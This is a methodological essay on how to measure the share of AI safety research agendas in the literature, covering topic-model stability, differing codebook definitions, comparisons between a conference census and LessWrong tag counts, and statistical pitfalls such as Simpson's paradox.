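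If every year's papers are relabelled with the current codebook, the measurement no longer depends on names, and this is now cheap enough to do for whole conferences. But it applies today's idea of the agenda to people who may not have shared it. Under Silva's rule for interpretability, a 2017 study of where a translation model stores grammar might count as safety research, even if its authors were interested only in language. Relabelling would therefore measure how much earlier work is relevant to safety today, and could make the early field look larger than anyone at the time thought it was.

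Hand-checked samples from each year can show how much a search's sensitivity has changed. Suppose a keyword list finds 12 of 40 known interpretability papers from 2018, but 36 of 40 from 2025. If the raw counts are 60 and 630, and there are no false matches, the corrected counts are 200 (60 ÷ 0.3) and 700 (630 ÷ 0.9). The agenda then grew 3.5-fold, rather than the 10.5-fold implied by the raw counts. This correction is rough, because with only 40 papers in the sample, the true count for 2018 could be from about 130 to 330.

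The people checking the model's labels should label the papers themselves before seeing its answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their own scores with a language model's on two scales, and the initial agreement (κ) was 0.48 and 0.38. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their scores if they were convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some changes presumably corrected real mistakes, but others could have come from being persuaded by a fluent explanation. The initial scores are therefore a better test of the model.

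A study can also report a strict and a broad search for the same agenda. If the strict search rises from 20 papers to 160 while the broad one rises only from 400 to 480, much of the strict search's growth could come from renaming. If both grow at a similar rate, renaming is a less likely explanation. The broad search can also mislead, because it includes unrelated papers with their own trend. For interpretability, the genealogy's searches with and without the bare word would suit this comparison.

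### Texts that sound more alike

AI-assisted writing can change the vocabulary of every agenda at once. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 20,259 language-processing papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. About 13% of the words found in both periods had become significantly more or less common. Some changes came from new subjects, with "prompt" rising and "embedding" falling, while others were stylistic, such as "utilize" replacing "use".

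To separate the two, Miletić and Falk had a language model improve 3,000 passages written before ChatGPT was released. The words that became more common both in these rewrites and in the later papers were almost all general vocabulary, not technical terms. The rewrites also tended to use a less varied vocabulary, although not on every measure. Miletić and Falk cite Lin and Zhu (2025), who found that scientific writing had become more uniform since ChatGPT's release.

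More uniform writing could raise the similarity between papers even if their subjects stayed the same. This would affect measures such as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's yearly similarity between safety and ethics papers, and any count that uses a fixed similarity threshold. Raising every similarity by 0.02 has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.93 to 0.91, which tripled the measured share in the earlier invented example.

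An analyst can test whether polishing by a language model changes the agenda's measured share by having a model polish a few hundred abstracts from before 2022 and measuring the share again. The research is the same, so any change must come from the rewriting.

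## Do topic boundaries hold when the model or definition changes?

An agenda's measured share can change even when the papers stay the same. Most topic models and clustering programs use random numbers, so running one twice can produce different topics. Researchers also disagree about what belongs to an agenda, and changing the codebook can add or remove hundreds of papers.

### Running the same program twice

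Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016), in *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, ran LDA twice on posts from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, changing only the order of the posts. Each run had 40 topics. They matched each topic in the first run to the closest topic in the second and compared the top nine words. Only three topics kept all nine. In the published table, 21 topics shared five words or fewer with their closest match, although the text gives the number as 25. The topic on Python programming shared only three, so a chart of Python's share could depend on the order of the posts.

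Tuning LDA's settings made the topics much more stable, but it took three to five times as long. The best settings differed between datasets, so an alignment study can't simply copy them from another field.

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, developed a fuller test of stability:

1. Fit a reference model to the whole corpus.
2. Draw 100 random samples, each with 80% of the documents, and fit a model to each.
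3. Pair each sample's topics with the reference topics, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Average the similarity over all pairs and samples.

One way to compare two topics is to average the overlap between their ranked word lists, first using only the top word from each, then the top two, and so on. The overlap at each depth is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words. If one run gives "circuit, feature, neuron" and another gives "feature, circuit, attention", the overlap is 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and 0.5 at depth three, so the similarity is 0.5. Words near the top count most because they are included at more depths.

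Greene and colleagues applied the test to NMF on eight collections of news articles and Wikipedia pages. In one New York Times collection, a model with four topics often, but not always, split sport into baseball and basketball. An interpretability topic could similarly contain 10% of papers in one run and 6% in another, with the other 4% in a separate topic. Adding the two topics together would solve this if the analyst notices the split.

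A stable model can also have unhelpful boundaries. A five-topic model of Wikipedia pages scored 0.87 out of 1 for stability, even though one topic was an apparently incoherent collection of pages that didn't fit the other four. For Guardian articles, both three and six topics gave relatively stable results, but the three-topic model combined books, fashion and music into a single culture topic, so it gave no separate share for music.

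Small subjects are especially likely to disappear this way. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) used Greene and colleagues' method and found high stability even with more than 25 topics. Its final model had 20 topics, but a 40-topic model had separate topics for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells.

The stability score also depends on how topics are matched between runs. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared its topics with those from five other random seeds (the numbers that start the random process) and let one topic match several, so splits and merges lowered the score less. This suited the paper's aim of finding topics that vanished entirely. One-to-one matching is better for measuring a topic's share of the literature, because a split changes that share.

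### Comparing documents instead of words

The adjusted Rand index measures whether two runs group the same documents together. It starts from the pairs of documents that both runs put in one cluster, then corrects for chance:

*adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both runs − number expected by chance) ÷ (maximum number − number expected by chance)*

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A high value can still hide a large change in one agenda. Suppose 1,000 papers form ten clusters of 100, and a second run moves 50 interpretability papers into a neighbouring cluster. Interpretability's share falls from 10% to 5%, but the index is still 0.92 because the other eight clusters are unchanged. Variation in the agenda's share is therefore worth reporting alongside the index.

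In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues compared LDA with four newer topic models based on neural networks. They kept the number of topics fixed, varied the other settings, and found that LDA's topics were significantly more stable. In one example, LDA's topic on hurricanes kept nine of its top ten words even in the least similar run. They also reviewed 35 papers that introduced neural topic models and found that none had compared models on stability.

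In BERTopic, much of the randomness comes from UMAP, the step that reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions. *ibUMAP* (2026) reports running several versions of UMAP five times on each dataset. Without a fixed seed, no version gave identical output in all five runs on any dataset. With a fixed seed, the standard version always gave identical output, but a version for graphics processors gave a different result in one run on one of 71 datasets. Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a measured share of the literature, but another seed might have given a different share.

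*TriTopic* (2026) puts the adjusted Rand index between runs of standard implementations at only about 0.72, though the paper introduces a competing method, so this figure calls for some caution. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) analysed 1,140 BERTopic runs on two collections. On the larger one, the number of unassigned sentences ranged from 41,846 to 62,180, a difference of almost 50%. Compton changed the settings between runs without fixing the random seed, so this range doesn't show how much of the variation came from chance.

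Changing only the random seed first, and then one setting at a time, would separate the effect of the seed from the effect of each setting. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026), a study of medical misinformation, includes a seed check on one dataset, with ten UMAP seeds and everything else fixed. For an alignment corpus, the next settings to vary would be the minimum cluster size and the number of dimensions.

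New documents can change old results as well. If an analyst adds papers from 2026 and refits the model, the topic boundaries may move for every year, including 2020. The analyst can check for this by comparing the 2020–2025 shares from the old and new models before publishing the longer trend.

There is less evidence about language models that generate their own topics. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people preferred the models' topics, but the topics lacked stability and exactness. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) cites work that found highly consistent topics, but warns that the models sometimes produce topic words that are not in the documents. Neither paper reports how much a topic's share varies between runs, so anyone using these methods would have to measure it.

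### Why coherent topics can have unstable shares

Analysts often choose a model by its coherence, meaning how strongly each topic's top words tend to occur together. The usual measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives each pair of words the score

*NPMI = log[P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))] ÷ −log P(both words)*

If "sparse" and "autoencoder" each appear in 2% of abstracts and appear together in 1%, they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance. Their score is log(25) ÷ −log(0.01), or 0.70. A topic's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words, usually the top ten.

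The coherence formula doesn't include the number of papers in a topic. If one run put 70 papers in an interpretability topic and another put 110 there, the two topics would have the same coherence as long as their top ten words were the same.

*LR-Robot* (2026), a tool for literature reviews, tries random combinations of BERTopic settings and keeps the one with the best topic quality, measured by coherence and by how few top words the topics share. This should produce topics that are easy to name, but a combination that scores slightly worse could give an agenda quite a different share of the literature. Coherence also isn't always a good guide to readability. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) found that one model could score better than another on automatic measures when human judges saw no corresponding difference.

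In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested LDA on documents whose true topics were known. They generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents from the same ten topics and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics were generally more similar to each other than to the true ones. An interpretability topic could therefore appear in every run and still have the wrong boundary.

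Coherence was also an unreliable guide to the number of topics. When the true topics overlapped, coherence was generally highest with fewer than ten topics, because merging related topics can still give a coherent list of words. Alignment agendas overlap a lot, so choosing the most coherent model could merge the small ones. The researchers compared only the topics' words, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error in an agenda's share of the literature would be.

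### The same papers under two definitions

A language model with a codebook avoids most of these problems, but its results depend on the definition. Silva checked this using 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. The table shows where Silva's screening stage put them.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
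| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies' labels mostly agree on ethics but not on safety. Roytburg and Miller's labels cover 1,882 safety papers and 2,091 ethics papers, so the two fields look about equal in size. Silva's labels for the same 4,317 papers give roughly 680 safety and 1,940 ethics papers, which makes ethics almost three times as large.

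Even 27.3% probably overstates the agreement on safety, because it comes from Silva's permissive first screen. The second stage dropped almost a third of the papers that the first had classified as safety.

Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition that includes robustness and interpretability. Their keyword list contains "distributional shift" and "formal verification", but also ordinary research terms such as "testing" and "validation". In their test, the keywords matched 41.3% of papers that weren't about safety. Two people checked 120 decisions by the language model that filtered the matches, and agreed with 109 and 113 of them. This agreement doesn't conflict with Silva's results, because the two people judged the papers by the same broad definition, and two studies can each apply their own definition well but still disagree about most safety papers.

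Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability class to safety. That would raise the agreement on Roytburg and Miller's safety papers from 27.3% to 58.3%. About 600 of those papers would still fall outside safety because Silva's model put them under general machine learning. Silva argues that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system avoids relying on overoptimistic estimates. Either model could also have misclassified some of them, and someone would have to read a sample to find out.

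The comparison also starts with papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it can't show how many of Silva's safety papers they missed. They acknowledge that a different taxonomy could change their results.

### Two conference counts that nearly agree

Silva's yearly safety shares are much closer to those of the 2026 census of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, with gaps of at most 0.3 percentage points in 2024 and 2025. But some subdomain counts differ widely. The census has 298 papers on adversarial robustness to Silva's 127, and 286 on red-teaming to Silva's 422.

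Part of the difference comes from the choice of papers. For 2020–2025, the two studies have almost the same number of papers from the three shared conferences, 41,114 in the census and 40,885 in Silva's corpus. Of the census's 2,328 safety papers, 1,320 date from those years and 1,008 from 2019 or 2026, which Silva doesn't cover. If Silva's model also found 1,320 at those conferences, about 860 of its 2,182 safety papers came from the other seven venues.

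The census and Silva's count cover different papers, which could explain some of the gaps between them. The census has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 44 more than Silva's 11, and those 44 could easily have been published in 2026. The extra red-teaming papers in Silva's count could come from natural language processing conferences.

The gap in adversarial robustness is harder to explain this way. If both models had labelled the shared papers identically, at least 171 of the census's 298 robustness papers would have to come from 2019 and 2026. Robustness would then make up at least 17% of safety papers in those two years, but less than 10% in 2020–2025. That would be surprising, since robustness was the census's largest subdomain in 2020–2022 and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

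More likely, the two studies divided research on attacks differently. A paper that breaks a language model's safeguards and proposes a defence could count as either red-teaming or robustness. Silva's codebook puts both in one larger group. Sorting the census's subdomains into Silva's seven groups brings the two studies much closer:

| Group | Census | Silva |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 710 (30.5%) | 779 (35.7%) |
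| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 584 (25.1%) | 549 (25.2%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Safeguards, evaluations, scheming, control and similar work | 305 (13.1%) | 259 (11.9%) |
| Scalable oversight and multi-agent safety | 209 (9.0%) | 132 (6.0%) |
| Governance, forecasting and AI welfare | 36 (1.5%) | 28 (1.3%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |

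The combined share for red-teaming and robustness is almost identical, although some of the match could be chance because the years and venues differ. The share for interpretability and monitoring may be lower in the census because it includes papers from 2026, as that share was already falling in Silva's data.

The two studies are not fully independent. All 17 of the census's safety subdomains also appear among Silva's 19, so the codebooks probably share a source. Both studies also use related DeepSeek models, so if these models tend to misclassify a certain kind of language-model research as safety research, both counts will be too high.

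Silva reran the analysis with Gemma, a model from another company. Gemma would have passed 12.5% of the corpus through the screen, compared with 12.1% for the original model. On a sample of 363 papers, the two models chose the same subdomain group 85% of the time. The results seem fairly robust to the choice of model, but Gemma used the same prompts, so the rerun did not test other definitions.

### Citation clusters

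Citations offer a check that depends less on wording, because researchers who use different terms may still cite the same papers. CSET's Map of Science groups papers from all fields by their citation links. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used it to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal.

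The researchers first searched for clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. This gave 42 clusters. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a random sample of abstracts from each cluster. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Up to 95% of the papers in a cluster could lack the keywords and still be counted, but the method still depends partly on vocabulary because it would have missed any cluster in which fewer than 5% of papers used them.

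Citation clusters don't follow the boundaries of agendas exactly either. Judging by the samples, about 4,200 of the 5,004 papers in the two interpretability clusters were relevant. Five other clusters on the shortlist contained roughly 530 relevant papers in total, but Toner and Acharya left these clusters out because most of the papers in them were about something else. One of the five covered language processing and included studies of how neural networks represent language, the kind of work that some researchers later called mechanistic interpretability.

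The clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. The map had a major update before the report came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new ones. To measure a trend, it would be safer to save the cluster memberships from one version of the map and use them for every year. Very recent papers are also difficult to cluster because few others have cited them yet.

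The eight clusters made up less than 1% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated safety's share at 2%, or about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. It used a wider definition, and its examples of prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The two studies also cover different periods and count papers differently, so the gap between their estimates doesn't isolate the effect of the definition.

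In a study of alignment agendas, citation clusters would probably work best as a second test of a trend. If the number of papers labelled as interpretability tripled while the matching citation cluster barely grew, either the labels or the cluster's boundary would need checking.

### Reporting a range

Readers can't see any of this variation when only one run is published. Hoyle and colleagues found that combining the output of several runs reliably worked better than using one. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) groups the topics from repeated runs to measure how stable each topic is.

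An analyst can record how often each paper lands in the topic that matches a single agenda. Suppose that in 20 runs on 1,000 papers, 60 papers are in the interpretability topic every time, 40 are there in half of the runs, and the rest never are. The average share is (60 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 8%. Counting only the 60 papers that are always there gives 6%, and counting all 100 that ever appear gives 10%. The 40 papers that appear in half of the runs are the best ones for a person to read.

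Variation between definitions needs its own range, because averaging a narrow definition with a broad one produces a number that fits neither. Trends should also use the same method at both ends. Here is an invented example:

| Method | Share in 2024 | Share in 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow codebook | 4% | 6% | 50% |
| Broad codebook | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Clustering, at least 10 papers per cluster | 5% | 8% | 60% |

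Across methods, the agenda's estimated share of the literature is 4–10% for 2024 and 6–14% for 2026. Every method shows that share growing by between 40% and 60%, although the two ranges overlap heavily. This growth is the most reliable part of the result, and the yearly ranges alone don't show it.

The range also depends on which settings the analyst considers reasonable. Choosing them before calculating any shares, and listing those left out, makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result. An extreme setting can make the range uselessly wide. With a minimum cluster size of 500, for example, a small agenda's share would be zero.

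## Why do forums, workshops and conferences show different pictures?

AI control has hundreds of posts on LessWrong but hardly any papers at the main machine-learning conferences. The 2026 census of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS found nine control papers among 2,328 safety papers, plus five on model organisms and two on AI welfare. LessWrong's tag index lists 771 posts under "AI Control" and 153 under "AI Rights / Welfare". It has no tag for model organisms, so someone would have to label the posts to count those on that topic.

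These figures use different definitions. Each safety paper in the census has one main subdomain, whereas forum users can give a post many tags, and anyone can create a new tag.

The forum also lacks a good count of alignment posts to use as a denominator. A reply in *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?* explains that no tag covers all of alignment and nothing else. The closest is "AI", with 20,017 posts. About 12 of the 15 posts with the highest relevance scores under that tag were about alignment, but lower-ranked posts may differ. The index now includes "AI Alignment" and "AI Safety" tags, with only 8 and 99 posts respectively.

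Comparing two agendas within the same outlet avoids this problem, because the denominator cancels out. The table uses interpretability as the reference.

| Agenda | LessWrong posts | Conference papers | Posts per 100 on interpretability | Papers per 100 on interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 1,493 | 657 | 100 | 100 |
| Governance | 1,132 | 26 | 76 | 4 |
| Control | 771 | 9 | 52 | 1.4 |
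| Deceptive alignment, or scheming and deception | 384 | 34 | 26 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 345 | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| AI welfare | 153 | 2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Scalable oversight | 59 | 164 | 4 | 25 |

The ratio of control to interpretability work is about 38 times as high on the forum as at the conferences. Scalable oversight seems less common on the forum by the same measure, mostly because two oversight methods, debate and iterated amplification, have their own tags, with 150 and 72 posts. Adding them would raise the forum figure from 4 to as many as 19 posts per 100 on interpretability.

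The control tag also includes posts that have little to do with control. LessWrong's *AI Control* page defines control as plans for staying safe even if AI systems try to subvert the safeguards, but the posts under the tag include "The Optimization Theory of Existence" and "Current state of AI bias benchmarks". About a fifth of the first 100 posts listed, and more than two fifths of the next 50, have a score of 1 or less, which usually means that few readers besides the author voted for them.

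Stray posts can't explain the whole gap. If only a quarter of the 771 posts were really about control, there would still be 13 for every 100 on interpretability, about nine times the conference figure of 1.4. The census's rule of one label per paper probably matters more. Control researchers often study ways to monitor AI systems, and the census has a separate category for monitoring, with 53 papers. Counting all of those as control would raise the conference figure to about 9 per 100, still well below the 52 for posts.

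### From a project to a conference paper

Researchers have to submit a paper and referees have to accept it before a conference count can include it:

*share of accepted papers = share of research × (agenda's submission rate ÷ overall submission rate) × (agenda's acceptance rate ÷ overall acceptance rate)*

Most of the gap is more likely to come from what researchers submit and how the two counts define control than from referees' decisions. Suppose the forum showed the true balance of research, and researchers submitted the same fraction of their work on control as on interpretability. If referees accepted 25% of interpretability papers, they would have to accept only 0.7% of control papers to produce a 38-fold gap.

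Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, while AI ethics has FAccT and AIES. Safety papers therefore usually go to referees from general machine learning. A doctoral student may need a peer-reviewed publication, but a researcher at a small safety organisation may care more about reaching colleagues quickly.

Some forum posts would also be hard to turn into conference papers. The first ten posts under the control tag include a podcast transcript and four posts that question or criticise the agenda. Other work is too early to write up. Arb Research processed all Alignment Forum posts for its 2025 review, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already become a paper.

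A few prolific authors can greatly affect a forum count. Kirchner and colleagues found that most researchers in their 2022 collection had published fewer than five documents, while six had published more than 60. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 documents in the alignment foundations cluster. Posts usually had one author or a small team, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Counting distinct authors as well as documents would show whether an agenda is growing because more people are working on it or because the same people are writing more.

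Forum authors can also publish one project in several parts. Between 19 and 25 March 2025, Ryan Greenblatt posted five pieces on control, including two overviews and a post on which threats to prioritise. Together they take 88 minutes to read, by the forum's estimate. A conference author would probably have combined this material into one or two papers. By comparison, the whole census contains nine control papers. An analyst can merge posts from the same project, but has to decide which posts belong together.

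The measured share also depends on the choice of forum. The Alignment Forum is more selective than LessWrong because only approved members can post there directly, although members and moderators can promote posts from LessWrong. A newcomer's post with one vote is therefore likely to be in a LessWrong count but not an Alignment Forum count. Using the Alignment Forum excludes many stray posts, but the resulting share partly reflects which researchers are members and what they choose to promote.

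### How much does delay explain?

A forum post can appear the day its author finishes it, while a workshop paper takes a few months. For its workshops in December 2026, NeurIPS suggested that authors submit by 29 August and required organisers to announce decisions by 29 September. Main conferences often take about half a year from submission to the meeting, and a rejected paper has to start again elsewhere.

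Delay lowers the measured share of a growing agenda, because this year's proceedings contain research from an earlier period. If the share grows by a factor *g* each year and the delay is *d* years, then

*share in the proceedings = share in current research ÷ gᵈ*

If an agenda's share doubles every year and the proceedings lag by one year, they would show half the current share. A 38-fold gap would require a lag of more than five years. The central posts on control date from late 2023 and early 2024, so at that rate of growth, the lag can explain only a small part of control's near absence from the proceedings.

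To test for delay, an analyst can compare each year's forum share with the next year's conference share. If this one-year shift makes the two trends match, delay is a good explanation. If the conference share stays low for several years, researchers are probably not turning the forum work into conference papers.

### Workshops choose their subjects in advance

Workshops can include newer research than the main conferences, but their organisers often invite work on a single agenda. For example, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* calls for papers on all aspects of mechanistic interpretability. An agenda's share of all workshop papers therefore depends heavily on whether it has a workshop of its own.

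Conferences reject most proposals for workshops:

| Conference in 2026 | Valid proposals | Accepted workshops | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 22% |

ICLR (2026) based the number of workshops on the rooms available. NeurIPS spread its 102 workshops over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, where rooms were also limited. Neu and Paquette selected ICML's workshops themselves, without outside reviewers (*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). They believed about 70 of the proposals would have made great workshops, and their final choice partly reflected their "personal taste as scientists".

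The chairs also wanted a wide range of topics. At least 60 proposals, almost a quarter of the total, had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, but the chairs accepted only a handful of these. The mix of accepted workshops therefore understates how popular the most common subjects are.

The ICML 2026 programme has workshops on mechanistic interpretability, technical AI governance and pluralistic alignment, which deals with people's differing values. None is named after control, model organisms or AI welfare. Control researchers had no call for papers aimed specifically at them, but they could submit to a broader workshop, such as the one on the safety and security of AI agents.

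*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that submissions to the workshop rose from 143 at ICML 2024 to 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. The 801 submissions outnumber the 657 interpretability papers that the census found at all three main conferences since 2019, but they include rejected papers. The workshop also welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted or that were under review at NeurIPS, so adding workshop and conference papers together would count some research twice.

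The workshop also moved between conferences. A study that covered only ICML would include it in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025, which could look like a temporary drop in interpretability research.

Even within one workshop, submissions and acceptances can grow at different rates. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (roughly 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (roughly 190), which accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's total growth. An automatic detector tended to flag more of the text in these papers as AI-generated than average, and papers with a lot of flagged text were accepted much less often. Over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

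The rules for acceptance also changed. The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters at the venue, but a new category of virtual posters let it accept other good papers beyond that limit.

AI-written reviews may also be changing which papers are accepted. In 2024 the detector classified almost every review as human-written, but by 2026 it flagged the entire text of 17% of reviews as AI-generated. Arditi and colleagues found that, for 24 heavily AI-generated papers, scores in AI-generated reviews were on average 1.38 points higher than in human-written ones. The sample is small, but if AI-generated reviews become more common, more lenient reviewing could partly explain a later rise in accepted papers.

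### Whose choices do conference papers reflect?

The census team also checked whether safety papers had links to listed safety organisations, training programmes or funders, either through an author's affiliation or a mention in the acknowledgments. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had such a link. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose full text the team could obtain had one.

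The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, but the number without a link grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The 2019 percentage is very uncertain because it comes from only nine papers (95% Wilson interval 27% to 81%), but even the lower end is well above the 16% for 2026, so the decline is probably real. The search also missed some links, including an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

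Recent conference shares therefore mostly reflect the choices of researchers outside the listed organisations. If 10% of the 150 linked papers were about control and none of the other 804 were, control would make up only 1.6% of the total. Calculating an agenda's share separately for linked and unlinked papers would show the difference.

A link between a paper and an organisation doesn't show that the organisation chose the topic, since one co-author or a small grant is enough to count as a link. Across all years, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers and OpenAI on 74, but many of those papers had lead authors from other institutions. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers.

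Grants are also a poor guide to what researchers publish. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that interpretability received about 37 times as much research attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict, while funding for governance outpaced publications. The $1 million probably leaves out a lot of spending, because AI companies pay for much interpretability research through salaries and computing.

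### When a post and a paper look different to a model

Some differences between outlets come from writing style. A forum post may begin with a personal anecdote and a paper with a formal abstract, even if both report the same experiment. Style may partly explain why posts and papers tended to fall in different regions of Kirchner and colleagues' map, although their content also differed, with more theory on the forum and more applied work on arXiv.

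Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested how a document's source affects its embedding. They combined 3,211 texts (newspaper articles, congressional bill summaries and presidential executive orders) that already had labels for 21 policy subjects. They sorted the embeddings into 21 clusters and measured purity, the fraction of texts whose subject is the most common one in their cluster. With the MiniLM model, purity was only 27%.

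They next removed the information about each text's source, using a method called LEACE. It looks for a transformation *P* that changes the embeddings *x* as little as possible:

*minimise the average of |Px − x|², subject to Cov(Px, source) = 0*

The condition means the adjusted embeddings have no linear relationship with the source. With two outlets, posts and papers would have the same average embedding. In the policy test, the adjustment raised MiniLM's purity from 27% to 41%. All ten models improved, although some barely improved on certain pairs of sources.

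The correction can also remove real differences. If forum posts contain more theory than papers, giving both groups the same average embedding will make their subjects look more alike than they are. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can introduce bias when source and content are related. Estimating it from research published as both a forum post and a paper can reduce this risk, because the two versions share a subject.

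Such pairs can also test whether a model labels posts and papers consistently. Here is an invented test with 200 pieces of research, each with a post and a paper:

| | Paper labelled as on the agenda | Paper labelled as off it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post labelled as on the agenda | 30 | 14 |
| Post labelled as off it | 4 | 152 |

The agenda's measured share is 22% among the posts (44 of 200) and 17% among the papers (34 of 200). The research is identical, so the five-point gap must come from the form of the text. Only the 18 pairs with different labels contribute to the gap, and the 95% margin of error is about four points:

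*margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n*

Here *b* and *c* are the two numbers of mismatched pairs, 14 and 4, and *n* is 200. The test works for embeddings, keyword searches and language models. It should leave out posts that just copy the paper's abstract, because the two texts would be almost the same. Posts that became papers are probably more formal than the average post, so the real effect of style could be larger than the test measures.

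### Why outlets should not simply be pooled

Even with perfect labels, combining outlets can reverse a trend. Here is an invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum posts on the agenda | 80 of 400 (20%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Papers on the agenda | 12 of 600 (2%) | 108 of 3,600 (3%) |
| All documents on the agenda | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 208 of 4,000 (5.2%) |

The agenda's share rises both on the forum and among papers, but its pooled share falls by four percentage points, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because papers have grown from 60% to 90% of the corpus, and the agenda is much less common in them than on the forum.

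The pooled share is a weighted average of the shares in each outlet. If *w* is an outlet's fraction of the corpus and *s* is the agenda's share within that outlet, the change between two years splits into two parts:

*change in pooled share = Σ (average w × change in s) + Σ (average s × change in w)*

The averages are over the two years, and the sums are over all outlets. The first sum is the within-outlet effect, which comes from changes in the agenda's share inside each outlet. The second is the mix effect, which comes from changes in the relative size of the outlets. In the example:

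- The within-outlet effect is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = +2.0 percentage points.
- The mix effect is 22.5 × (−0.3) + 2.5 × 0.3 = −6.0 percentage points.

Together they give the observed fall of 4.0 points. The within-outlet effect would be +2.6 with the first year's weights instead of the average, and +1.4 with the second year's. It is positive in each case because the agenda's share rose in both outlets.

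Another option is to keep the weights fixed. With 40% forum posts and 60% papers in both years, the combined share rises from 9.2% to 11.8%. With 10% forum posts and 90% papers, it rises from 3.8% to 5.2%. The combined share depends on the weights, so a chart with a separate line for each outlet is usually easier to interpret.

Changing how documents are collected can also change an agenda's overall share, even if its share within each source stays the same. When Kirchner and colleagues added the arXiv papers their classifier found, forum posts fell from 75% to 29% of the corpus, which would have lowered the overall share of any agenda concentrated on the forum.

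New workshops have the opposite effect on the agendas they serve. If a workshop with 200 papers, all on the agenda, appears in year 2 of the example, the pooled share for that year is 9.7% instead of 5.2%, a slight rise from year 1 rather than a fall. The workshop has no year 1 share, so the simplest choice is to count its whole contribution in the mix effect. The within-outlet effect then stays at about +2.0 points, while the mix effect shrinks from −6.0 to −1.5 points.

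## Can a rising share show that an agenda is crowded?

When an agenda's share of the literature rises, a funder may conclude that the agenda is crowded and that new money would do more elsewhere. That conclusion depends on three separate claims:

- The agenda's share rose.
- The rise is larger than chance and measurement error would produce.
- An extra project on the agenda now adds less than it would have added before.

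A share is direct evidence only about the first two. It measures how much of the literature addresses the agenda, but not how much anyone learned from those papers or would learn from another one.

### Is the rise more than noise?

The usual test compares the change with how much the share would vary by chance:

*z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂)]*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two years, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of documents in those years, and *p* is the share for both years combined. If the underlying share has not changed, *z* falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

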